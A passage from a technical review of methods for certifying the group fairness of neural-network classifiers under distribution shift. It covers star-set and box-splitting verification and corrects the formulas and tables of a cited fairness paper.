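If both errors are at most δ, this becomes

δ ≤ (b − 0.8a) / 1.8

With certified rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the limit is 0.05/1.8, or about 0.028, so the proof holds only if each group's distribution misplaces less than about 2.8% of its members. With a larger error, the model may still pass the 80% rule, but the proof no longer guarantees it. If a method gives bounds on the rates instead of exact values, the auditor should use the upper bound for a and the lower bound for b.

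The tolerance depends on the rates as well as on their ratio:

| Advantaged group's rate | Disadvantaged group's rate | Ratio | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.006 |

An employer that hires one applicant in ten needs a much more accurate distribution than an employer that hires half. Even with a perfect ratio and a 50% acceptance rate, the distribution's error can be at most 5.6%.

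Such accuracy is hard to achieve. Suppose an auditor estimates the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features by counting n random records from a group. The average total variation error is at most ½√(1,023/n), so getting this bound down to 0.028 takes about 330,000 records per group. About 2,400 records are enough to estimate one model's acceptance rate with the same margin, by Hoeffding's inequality. This takes far fewer records because the auditor only has to limit the error for that model's acceptance region, whereas total variation is the largest error over all possible regions.

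An auditor who can draw random records from the right population would therefore do better running the model on them. The population distribution is more useful when the auditor has no such sample but has good outside information about the population.

### Changes in the size of groups

A population can also change after the audit. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example in which a classifier trained on US state data from 2014 violates demographic parity more on data from 2018. Some methods therefore prove fairness for a range of distributions. They get stronger results than the total variation bound by assuming that only certain aspects of the distribution change.

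*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines demographic shift as a change in how common each protected group is. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an algorithm by Giguere and colleagues for this case. The user states each group's share of the new population, either exactly or as a range. The algorithm trains a model on one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate a high-probability upper limit on the model's unfairness in the new population. If the limit is too high, the algorithm returns no model.

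For demographic parity, a change in the size of the groups being compared makes no difference if the people within each group stay the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show what does change. If the groups have acceptance rates r₀ and r₁ and the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall acceptance rate is

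r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

If the two groups have rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π goes from 0 to 1, but the ratio between the groups' rates stays at 0.5. Allowing a range of shares affects the ratio more when the shares are for another feature, such as living in a rural area.

Taturyan and colleagues train 30 models on data reweighted to different group shares and combine them. Their algorithm keeps the overall acceptance rate close to a target t across a range of shares by limiting the average squared deviation from t to a chosen value d. Leaving aside sampling error, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is then at most √d divided by the standard deviation of the shares. If the shares are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, keeping the gap within 0.05 requires a d of about 0.00013. The overall rate then stays within about 0.032 of t at every share in the range.

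The developer chooses the range, the target and d. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on census data from California and tested them on 11 other states. Their model's overall rate stayed closer to the target than the competing methods' rates did, but it still varied between states because the states differed in more than the size of their groups.

### Changes in who is qualified

The share of qualified people in a group can change too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies this case, assuming that within each group the distribution of features stays the same among qualified people and among unqualified people. Such a change affects demographic parity but not equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

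Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If half of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, the acceptance rates are 0.50 and 0.44, and the ratio is 0.88. If group B's qualified share falls to 30%, its acceptance rate falls to 0.38 and the ratio to 0.76. The model now fails the 80% rule, although its acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people haven't changed.

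The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy exact demographic parity at two different sets of qualification rates. A guarantee for a range of populations must therefore allow some disparity or limit how much these rates can vary. The paper also proposes an algorithm that estimates a new population's rates from unlabelled data and adjusts the model's decision thresholds accordingly.

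Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, allow both the group sizes and the qualification rates to change. They measure the change by the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²)

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The total variation distance is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance, so a Hellinger distance below about 0.020 guarantees a total variation distance below 0.028.

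The user sets a maximum distance ρ from the training distribution. The certificate covers every distribution within ρ in which all groups have the same share of qualified people. To calculate it, Kang and colleagues divide the population by group and label, into parts such as qualified women and unqualified men. They measure the model's average error in each part and find the mix of parts within ρ that gives the highest overall error. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the true maximum efficiently. The method needs only black-box access to the model and can allow for sampling error in the measurements.

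If the features within each part can change as well as the mix of parts, the method splits the problem into many smaller convex problems and uses the variance of the errors to bound the effect of the feature changes. Kang and colleagues compared the certified bounds with results on 30,000 randomly generated distributions for each setting. The bounds were close to the worst observed results when only the mix changed, but looser when the features changed too.

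Requiring equal qualification rates makes the certificate less useful to someone checking a real applicant pool. If half of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the certificate does not cover the actual population. With groups of equal size, the nearest distribution with equal rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.073, so there is no certificate for any smaller ρ. The certificate also bounds the model's error, not the demographic parity ratio. If the error is at most ε in every part, the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most ε, but when both rates are low, even a small difference can mean a low ratio.

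### Changes in people's features

The Wasserstein distance measures how far people's features must move to turn one distribution into another. One common version is the square root of the average squared distance moved. Raising everyone's income by a dollar can produce a total variation distance of 1, because none of the new incomes exactly matches an old one, but the Wasserstein distance is tiny.

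Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use this distance to find the worst group disparity near a test sample. Their method lets people's features change but fixes the number of people with each combination of group and label. The algorithm, DRUNE, measures how far each record is from the model's decision boundary, which requires white-box access. It then changes decisions, starting with those that increase the disparity most per unit of distance, until the total distance reaches the permitted limit. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi analyze models that do not take the protected attribute as an input, because law or policy often forbids using it, but they note that the method also applies to models that do.

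The calculation is simplest if nobody can move further than a fixed distance. In the worst case, everyone in the advantaged group who is within that distance of being accepted gets accepted, and everyone in the disadvantaged group who is within that distance of being refused gets refused. With acceptance rates of 0.50 and 0.45, if these people make up 2% of each group, the ratio of the rates falls to 0.43/0.52, or 0.83, and the model passes the 80% rule. If they make up 3%, the ratio falls to 0.42/0.53, or 0.79, and the model fails. The limit is again about 2.8%, but the auditor can now count the people near the boundary.

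Small groups are harder to certify. A simple bound from Ehyaei and colleagues divides the share of the population near the boundary by the smaller group's share. If 0.2% of the population is near the boundary and the smaller group is 5% of the population, the bound allows an extra disparity of 0.04.

They also prove that, with enough records, the worst disparity near the sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true disparity. To test this, they drew 1,000 records from HELOC, a home-equity credit data set, trained a model and calculated the worst disparity within a distance of 0.01 of the sample. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the result was usually above the disparity in the full data set. Because the samples came from that data set, the experiment tested protection against sampling error but not against people missing from the data.

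A radius of 0.01 gives little protection against a coverage gap. Suppose the data record urban residence as 0 and rural residence as 1. Moving a share m of the population from urban to rural gives a distance of √m, so a radius of 0.01 covers a shift of only 0.01% of the population. If rural people missing from the sample make up 10% of the population, the radius must be at least 0.32.

Wicker and colleagues certify a broad form of individual fairness, in which similar people must get similar scores. They regard a guarantee for every possible input as too strict, because it includes cases such as "a three-year-old billionaire" applying for a business loan. Their certificate instead covers every distribution within Wasserstein distance γ of a set of observed people. For each distribution, it limits the largest difference between a person's score and that of anyone sufficiently similar, averaged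 over people.

The algorithm encloses the people similar to each observed person in a box and uses interval arithmetic to limit how much the network's score can vary there. It then enlarges the boxes, dividing the permitted distance among them in the way that makes the average variation largest. The result is a sound upper bound for the observed people. The table gives results for networks with two layers of 256 units at γ = 0.1, where a bound of 1 guarantees nothing:

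| Prediction task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Bound, ordinary training | Accuracy, fairness training | Bound, fairness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

Obtaining the useful guarantees thus lowers accuracy by between 4 and 9.5 percentage points. The guarantees are also based on samples of 1,000 people, for which Wicker and colleagues' formula for sampling error adds a margin of about 0.043 at 95% confidence. This margin doubles the bound for income.

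### Who sets the distance

The person who sets the range largely determines how much a certificate is worth. The methods leave this decision to different people:

| Method | What can change | Who sets the range |
|---|---|---|
| Giguere and colleagues | Group sizes | User, from information about the new population |
| Taturyan and colleagues | Group sizes | Developer, before training |
| Kang and colleagues | Group sizes and qualification rates, and optionally other features | User |
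| Ehyaei and colleagues | Features, but not group or label | Auditor, taking account of sample size |
| Wicker and colleagues | Features | Auditor, from domain knowledge or measured differences between places |

Wicker and colleagues show how to base the distance on data. They measured the Wasserstein distances between census records from different US states and found worst-case values of 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for health insurance. Both are larger than the 0.1 they used to compare training methods, so certificates for 0.1 would not cover every shift between states. Similar records across states also don't guarantee that the records match the real population, because the survey could miss the same kind of people everywhere.

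An auditor can find the largest distance from the assumed population at which the model still passes, as in the total variation calculation, rather than choosing a distance in advance. A developer then cannot obtain a certificate by picking a conveniently small distance. Someone with better population data can measure how far the real population is from the assumed one and check whether the guarantee still applies.

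## Finding the regions a neural network accepts and weighing them by population

An auditor who has a population distribution still needs to know which combinations of features the model accepts. In a ReLU network, these combinations form a collection of polytopes. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues find the polytopes and add up their probability in six steps:

1. Fix the protected attribute at one group's value, such as "white".
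2. Push the set of all remaining inputs through the network, cutting it in two wherever a unit could be either on or off.
3. Keep the pieces that end in the favourable decision. Together they are the group's acceptance region. Do the same for the other group.
4. Find where the two regions overlap by joining the inequalities of each pair of polytopes.
5. Discard the overlaps that are empty.
6. Add up the probability of the remaining polytopes, using each group's population distribution.

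### Star sets

Running a network on a set takes the same operations as running it on one record: multiplying by weights, adding constants and replacing negative values with zero. The hard part is describing the set in a form that makes these operations fast. A polytope described by inequalities is easy to cut in two, because a cut only adds one more inequality. Multiplying it by weights is slow, however, because the computer has to convert the inequalities into a list of corners and back, as Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*.

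Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues therefore use star sets. A star set contains all points

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d

Here c is a fixed point, the columns of V are directions, and α is a list of numbers stating how far to go in each direction. The inequalities Cα ≤ d limit those numbers. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, set out the operations that a ReLU network needs:

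- **Applying a layer.** If the layer turns x into Wx + b, the new star has the fixed point Wc + b and the directions WV. The inequalities stay the same.
- **Cutting.** To keep only the points with h·x ≤ g, add the inequality (hV)α ≤ g − h·c.
- **Checking for emptiness.** The star is empty if no α satisfies all the inequalities. Linear programming, a standard way of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, can decide this.

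At each unit, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest values the unit can receive. If the value is never negative, the algorithm leaves the star unchanged. If it is never positive, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero. If it can be negative or positive, the algorithm splits the star in two and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative half.

The starting star has c = 0 and one direction for each feature, so α is the input. Later steps change c and V, but they only add inequalities to α. When a star reaches the end of the network, its inequalities therefore describe exactly the inputs that produced it. Requiring a score of at least zero then leaves the inputs that the network accepts.

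Applying a layer uses W and b, the network's weights and constants, which is why the method needs white-box access.

### A network with one feature

A small example shows the whole calculation. Let x be a test score between 0 and 1, let s be the protected attribute, and suppose the network accepts an applicant when

max(0, 2x − 0.4) − 0.2s − 0.4 ≥ 0

The term −0.2s disadvantages members of group 1. The starting star is x = α, with α between 0 and 1. The unit receives 2α − 0.4, which ranges from −0.4 to 1.6, so the algorithm cuts the star at α = 0.2, where this value is zero.

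| Piece | Output of the unit | Score if s = 0 | Accepted if s = 0 | Score if s = 1 | Accepted if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Nobody | −0.6 | Nobody |
| α from 0.2 to 1 | 2α − 0.4 | 2α − 0.8 | α ≥ 0.4 | 2α − 1 | α ≥ 0.5 |

The network accepts members of group 0 from a score of 0.4 and members of group 1 from 0.5. Suppose that test scores in group 0 are spread evenly, with a density of 1, and that low scores are more common in group 1, with a density of 2(1 − x). The acceptance rates are then

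Group 0: 1 − 0.4 = 0.60

Group 1: ∫ 2(1 − x) dx from 0.5 to 1 = 0.25

The demographic parity ratio is 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, so the network fails the 80% rule. Giving group 1 the same cutoff of 0.4 would raise its acceptance rate to 0.36 and the ratio to 0.60, still below the required 0.80. The higher cutoff accounts for only part of the disparity, and the rest comes from the difference in test scores.

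### Overlapping regions

An auditor who only wants the demographic parity ratio can stop here. To separate the effect of different cutoffs from the effect of different features, the auditor also needs the overlap between the two acceptance regions.

In the example, group 0's region has the inequalities x ≥ 0.4 and x ≤ 1, and group 1's has x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 1. A person in both regions satisfies all four, so the overlap runs from 0.5 to 1. Larger networks have many polytopes for each group, and the auditor must pair every polytope in one group's list with every polytope in the other's. Two lists of 1,000 produce a million pairs. Linear programming identifies the pairs whose inequalities contradict one another.

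The procedure assumes that the protected attribute is one of the network's inputs. If it isn't, both groups have the same acceptance region, and one analysis of the network is enough. *FairProof* (2024) also certifies fairness from a network's polytopes. It finds the polytopes for all features together, then fixes the values of the chosen features in the polytopes' inequalities.

### Three measures of unfairness

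The symbols ρ₀ and ρ₁ denote the two acceptance regions, and P₀ and P₁ denote the population distributions of the two groups. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues define three measures.

The *volumetric symmetric difference* (VSD) is the volume of the inputs that the network accepts for one group but not for the other:

VSD = volume(ρ₀ outside ρ₁) + volume(ρ₁ outside ρ₀)

The *weighted symmetric difference* (WSD) replaces volume with probability:

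WSD = P₀(ρ₀ outside ρ₁) + P₁(ρ₁ outside ρ₀)

*Net preference* (NP) applies one group's acceptance region to both populations, then does the same with the other group's region, and takes the larger difference:

NP = max(|P₀(ρ₀) − P₁(ρ₀)|, |P₀(ρ₁) − P₁(ρ₁)|)

In the example, the regions differ only between 0.4 and 0.5, so the VSD is 0.10. A tenth of group 0 has scores in that interval, and group 1 has no region of its own, so the WSD is also 0.10. With the cutoff at 0.4, the acceptance rates would be 0.60 and 0.36, a difference of 0.24. With the cutoff at 0.5, they would be 0.50 and 0.25, a difference of 0.25. The NP is therefore 0.25.

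Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues connect WSD and VSD with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. They connect NP with disparate impact, which can arise even when the same rule applies to everyone. In the example, the two add up to a gap of 0.35 between the groups' acceptance rates, with 0.10 coming from the different cutoffs and 0.25 from the different test scores.

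WSD counts only people who would lose the favourable decision if they belonged to the other group. In the example, 11% of group 1 have scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The network refuses them but would accept them as members of group 0, so WSD leaves them out. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also describe WSD as the percentage of each population whose decision would change, which does not match this count. WSD adds shares of two different groups, so it can be as high as 2 and is not a percentage of people.

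The VSD needs no population distribution, but it depends on how the developer scales the features. Suppose one person in the data has a test score of 10, and the developer rescales the scores so that the highest is 1. The interval from 0.4 to 0.5 becomes 0.04 to 0.05, and the VSD falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The network still makes the same decisions about the same people, and the WSD hardly changes.

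### Mistakes in the printed formulas

The formulas that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues print for WSD and NP do not match their explanations. They build WSD from a quantity called Advantage, which they explain as the share of one group that the network would refuse if its members belonged to the other group. The calculation should use the first group's distribution throughout, but the printed formula switches to the second group's distribution for the overlap:

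Advantage(0, 1) = P₀(ρ₀) − P₁(ρ₀ and ρ₁)

For NP, they explain that both groups should face the first group's acceptance region. The printed formula gives each group its own region:

Preference(0, 1) = P₀(ρ₀) − P₁(ρ₁)

The table applies both versions to the one-feature network.

| Quantity | As explained | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of group 0 over group 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Advantage of group 1 over group 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
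| WSD (sum of the two) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Preference for group 0 over group 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Preference for group 1 over group 0 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| NP (larger absolute value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The mistake in Advantage cancels out in WSD. Each version subtracts the overlap once with P₀ and once with P₁. The versions differ only in the order of these subtractions, so the sum is the same for every network and every pair of distributions.

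The mistake in Preference does not cancel out. As printed, NP is the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, which mixes disparate treatment with disparate impact, a flaw that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues criticize in an earlier measure. The printed formula also makes taking the larger of the two values pointless, because they always have the same size. Both facts suggest that the explanation gives the intended definition.

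### Adding up the probability

For one feature, the probability of a region is a simple integral. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues found direct integration too slow in more than two dimensions, so they divide the input space into an evenly spaced grid, cut each polytope along the grid lines, and multiply the volume of each piece by the density at that point of the grid. They calculate the volumes with a program called QHull.

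This makes the probability approximate even though the polytopes are exact. With ten grid cells of width 0.1, the acceptance rate for group 1 in the example comes out at 0.30 if the auditor uses the density at the left edge of each cell, and 0.20 if the auditor uses the right edge. The midpoint happens to give the correct 0.25 because this density is a straight line. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe the loss of precision as small, but they give no limit on the error, so their figures are estimates and not proofs.

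An auditor can turn the grid into a proof by using the lowest and highest density in each cell. In the example, ten cells prove that group 1's acceptance rate is between 0.20 and 0.30, and a hundred cells prove that it is between 0.245 and 0.255. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle with polynomials. It places one piecewise polynomial above the density and another below it, and integrates both exactly over the network's polytopes. This gives guaranteed limits on the probability that the network's score falls below any chosen value, and therefore on the acceptance rate. The limits approach the true probability as the pieces get smaller.

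If the density is itself made of polynomials, the answer is exact. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, develop it into a general method. They write the network, the group and the favourable decision as logical conditions and linear inequalities, and integrate the density over every polytope that satisfies them. A group's acceptance rate is then one such integral divided by another:

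Pr(accepted | group) = integral over accepted members of the group / integral over all members of the group

Polynomials suit this method because they can approximate any density as closely as the auditor likes and are easy to add, to multiply and to integrate over a polytope. Morettin and colleagues can also combine them with yes/no features and with distributions that take different forms in different parts of the population.

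In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues attach the distribution to the star set instead. Each of their sets, called a ProbStar, has a bell curve cut off at fixed limits, so the software can calculate the probability of each set that comes out of the network. Inputs outside the limits accounted for 1.34% of the probability in one test, and Tran and colleagues add this to the highest possible probability of a violation.

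Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues rescale every continuous feature so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the analysis covers only values from 0 to 1, it excludes, for example, anyone older than the oldest person in the data.

### How many regions there are

Every on/off pattern that matches some input produces its own star set. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues tested networks with 24 or 32 units, which can produce up to 16.8 million or 4.3 billion sets, but the actual number is usually far lower. According to Kofnov and colleagues, it grows only as a power of the network's width if the number of inputs and layers is fixed, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers. Networks with few continuous features are therefore much easier to analyze.

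Most evidence on running times comes from ACAS Xu, a set of networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 units. Bak and colleagues checked four safety properties in 180 tests, and their optimized software finished each test in less than ten minutes on a laptop. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran the exact star method in another tool, and it failed to finish 17 of 40 tests within 15 minutes.

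A safety check can stop as soon as it finds one violation, and Bak and colleagues achieved part of their speedup by finding violations early. Calculating an acceptance rate requires finding every accepted region, because each one contributes to the total.

Tran and colleagues' work is a closer comparison, since they calculate the probability of a violation. One ACAS Xu query produced 376,352 final sets and took about 21 minutes. When they dropped every set with a probability below 1 in 100,000, only 4,874 remained and the query took less than four minutes. But the answer changed from a single value of about 0.000009 to a range from 0.000004 to 0.054. A range that wide would be nearly useless for an employer that accepts one applicant in ten.

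It is also possible to avoid cutting altogether. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), one of the works that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues cite for star sets, includes an approximate version for this reason. In the form that Antal and colleagues describe, a triangle replaces the bent graph of each unit. If the value z that arrives at a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit's output y satisfies

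y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The star remains in one piece, with one new variable. It contains every output the network can produce, but now also includes some that the network cannot.

In the one-feature network, l is −0.4 and u is 1.6, so the upper limit on the unit's output is 1.6x. For group 0, the network certainly accepts scores of 0.4 or more and certainly refuses scores below 0.25. The approximation leaves the scores in between undecided, so group 0's acceptance rate is between 0.60 and 0.75. The same calculation gives a rate between 0.25 and 0.39 for group 1. The ratio of group 1's rate to group 0's is therefore at most 0.39/0.60, or 0.65, which proves without any cuts that the network fails the 80% rule.

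In deeper networks, the excess from one layer carries into the next, so the undecided part grows. The approximation can still be the better choice. In the 40 ACAS Xu tests by Tumlin and colleagues, it settled 25 and took less than a second on average, while the exact method settled 23.

### Experiments on COMPAS and census data

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues tested their measures on networks with three ("small") or four ("middle") hidden layers of eight units each. They trained one group of networks on 2,363 COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant's risk score was above or below 5. They trained the other on 43,031 records from ADULTS, a census data set, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The protected attribute was race, limited to white and African American.

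They trained each network in four ways:

- **Baseline:** on the original data.
- **Race permuted:** after randomly shuffling race among the training records, so that it no longer says anything about the outcome.
- **Data removed:** after deleting every training record for which changing the person's race would change the network's decision, then retraining and repeating.
- **Data augmented:** after adding a copy of each such record with the other race and the same outcome, then retraining and repeating.

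The last two procedures run for at most about 20 rounds, and augmentation also stops when the training data reach three times their original size. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues ran four trials for each data set and network size. The table gives the average WSD.

| Networks | Baseline | Race permuted | Data removed | Data augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, small | 0.1545 | 0.0288 | 0.0990 | 0.0230 |
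| COMPAS, middle | 0.1751 | 0.0175 | 0.1116 | 0.0492 |
| ADULTS, small | 0.0387 | 0.0231 | 0.0260 | 0.0086 |
| ADULTS, middle | 0.0626 | 0.0192 | 0.0218 | 0.0159 |

All three alternatives to the baseline reduced WSD on average, with little loss of AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Average AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 and never fell more than 0.006 below the baseline. AUC varied more in single trials. In one ADULTS trial, removing data lowered it from 0.838 to 0.821.

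The published NP averages for data removal and data augmentation mistakenly repeat the WSD averages. The next table gives the correct averages, recalculated from the four trials.

| Networks | Baseline | Race permuted | Data removed | Data augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, small | 0.381 | 0.216 | 0.295 | 0.089 |
| COMPAS, middle | 0.396 | 0.210 | 0.328 | 0.098 |
| ADULTS, small | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.030 |
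| ADULTS, middle | 0.154 | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.019 |

The error matters most for data removal on COMPAS. The published averages imply that data removal reduced NP by almost three quarters, but it actually reduced NP by about a fifth. The main conclusion of Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues still holds, because data augmentation produced the lowest NP in all 16 trials.

There may be other copying errors. In one ADULTS trial, the augmented network has exactly the same AUC and WSD as the baseline network but a different VSD, and it has the same NP as a smaller network.

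The training methods reduced unfairness by an average of 65.4% according to the abstract, but 65.1% according to the caption of the results table. Neither figure is labelled with the measure it refers to. Averaged over the three methods and four kinds of network, the reduction is about 63% for WSD and, with the corrected figures, 48% for NP.

### Which version of NP the experiments used

In their experiments, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues may have computed NP with the printed formula, which gives the gap between acceptance rates, rather than as they explain it. Shuffling race in the training data stops a network from learning to use race directly but leaves the proxies in place. NP as they explain it ignores direct use of race, so there is little reason for shuffling to lower it. Yet on COMPAS, NP fell by 0.165 for small networks and 0.185 for middle ones, slightly more than WSD did (0.126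 and 0.158), as expected if the printed formula was used.

If they did, the figures also show that none of the eight COMPAS baseline networks met the 80% rule. A gap of g between two rates means that the ratio of the smaller to the larger is at most 1 − g, because neither rate can exceed 1. The lowest NP among these networks was 0.344, so none could have had a ratio above 0.66. The augmented networks' NPs are too low to determine whether they met the rule unless the acceptance rates are also known, and Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues do not report those rates.

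A network that accepts everyone has a WSD, VSD and NP of zero, but its AUC can still be high because AUC depends only on how the network ranks people, not on its acceptance threshold. In the one-feature example, adding 1 to every score would make the network accept all applicants without changing their ranking, so all three measures would fall to zero and AUC would stay the same. Some of the improvement from data augmentation could have come from a shift of this kind, which cannot be ruled out from the published figures because the rates are missing.

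### Volume as a substitute for probability

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues recommend VSD as a substitute for WSD when no population distribution is available, because the network with the lowest VSD also had the lowest WSD in 11 of 16 trials. Choosing one of the four networks at random would pick the one with the lowest WSD in four trials on average, so VSD provides some information about WSD.

VSD picked the right network in seven of the eight COMPAS trials but only four of the eight ADULTS trials. The shorter 2023 workshop version by Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues reports only the ADULTS experiments but repeats the combined figure of 11 out of 16.

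The fourth ADULTS trial with middle-sized networks shows what can go wrong:

| Training method | AUC | WSD | VSD | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8306 | 0.1292 | 0.5266 | 0.2723 |
| Race permuted | 0.8324 | 0.0076 | 0.0560 | 0.1373 |
| Data removed | 0.8297 | 0.0447 | 0.2816 | 0.1365 |
| Data augmented | 0.8298 | 0.0020 | 0.1179 | 0.0136 |

An auditor who looked only at VSD would choose the network trained on permuted data, even though its WSD is almost four times that of the augmented network and its NP is ten times as high. The augmented network treats the races differently over a larger volume of inputs, but few people have those inputs.

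VSD is more useful for finding regions to investigate than for ranking networks. A VSD of zero means the network treats the groups alike throughout the volume the auditor analyzed, regardless of how the population is distributed. A high value shows only that the network uses the protected attribute somewhere in that volume.

### Limits on the number of features

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe a third data set, HEALTH, with 124,086 patient records, but they report no results for it. HEALTH has 11 continuous and 11 categorical features, compared with two of each in COMPAS and three continuous and five categorical features in ADULTS.

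The likely reason is the amount of computation required. With 11 continuous features and ten grid cells along each, the grid has 10¹¹ cells. A computer processing a million cells per second would need more than a day for a single polytope. The method also runs every combination of categorical values through the network. Eleven categorical features with ten possible values each give 10¹¹ combinations to analyze before the integration begins. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues use these two calculations to illustrate the limits of their method.

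They suggest faster ways to list a polytope's corners and calculate its volume, but these would leave the number of grid cells unchanged. Integrating polynomials exactly would remove the grid, and an uneven grid could have far fewer cells. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, concentrates its boxes near the boundary between different outcomes. Neither change would reduce the number of categorical combinations.

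Newer software that uses star sets does not yet calculate group fairness. Tran and colleagues list fairness among the features still in development. FairNNV, the fairness component of NNV3, checks one record at a time. For networks trained on census data, it proved for 87% to 89% of the records that changing only the sensitive attribute could not change the decision. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.10, that share fell to between 22% and 27%, and verification took about 99 seconds per record on the larger network. Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group fairness, which would allow a direct comparison with FairSquare.

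## Bounding acceptance rates by splitting the input space into boxes

The sides of a polytope can run at any angle, which makes its probability hard to calculate. Boxes are easier. If the features are independent, a box's probability is a product with one factor per feature:

Pr(box) = (F₁(u₁) − F₁(l₁)) × … × (Fₙ(uₙ) − Fₙ(lₙ))

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits on feature i, and Fᵢ(v) is the probability that the feature is at most v. In the hiring example, 34.1% of majority applicants attended a college ranked between 15 and 25, and 34.1% have between 10 and 15 years of experience. The box of applicants who meet both conditions has a probability of about 11.7%.

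Boetius and colleagues note that mixtures and many Bayesian networks also give simple formulas for the probability of a box. Normal distributions with correlated features do not, so the verifier writes the correlated features as weighted sums of independent ones, adds this conversion to the network as an extra first layer, and works with boxes of the independent features.

The drawback is that few acceptance regions consist of boxes. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that no finite number of rectangles exactly fills a triangle. But an auditor who wants to know whether the demographic parity ratio reaches 0.8 needs only bounds on the acceptance rates that are tight enough to put the ratio on one side of that threshold.

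A verifier can bound a model's acceptance rate by cutting the input space into boxes that do not overlap. If the model accepts everyone in some of the boxes, the total probability of those boxes is a lower bound on the acceptance rate. If it rejects everyone in others, 1 minus their total probability is an upper bound. The remaining boxes are undecided, and their total probability is the gap between the two bounds.

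### Halving boxes in the one-feature network

The one-feature network from the previous section accepts members of group 0 with test scores of at least 0.4. A verifier is not given this cutoff. It starts with a single box containing all test scores x from 0 to 1 and computes the range of the network's output over that box. The quantity 2x − 0.4 lies between −0.4 and 1.6, so the unit outputs between 0 and 1.6. Subtracting 0.4 gives a final output between −0.4 and 1.2. The network accepts when this output is at least zero. Because the range includes values both below and above zero, the box is undecided, and the verifier cuts it in half.

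| Halving | Box that the verifier cuts | What it finds | Still undecided | Bounds on group 0's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Accepts everyone from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | Refuses everyone from 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Refuses everyone from 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.375 to 0.5 | Accepts everyone from 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

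Group 0's true acceptance rate is 0.60. If group 1's rate is already known to be 0.25, the verifier can stop after the first halving. Group 0's rate is then at least 0.5, so the ratio of group 1's rate to group 0's is at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the network fails the 80% rule.

Finding both groups' acceptance rates by halving boxes takes slightly longer. Low test scores are more common in group 1, where a score falls between a and b with probability (1 − a)² − (1 − b)². The ratio of group 1's acceptance rate to group 0's is at least group 1's lower bound divided by group 0's upper bound, and at most group 1's upper bound divided by group 0's lower bound.

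| Halvings for each group | Group 0's rate | Group 1's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.563 | 0.33 to 1.13 |
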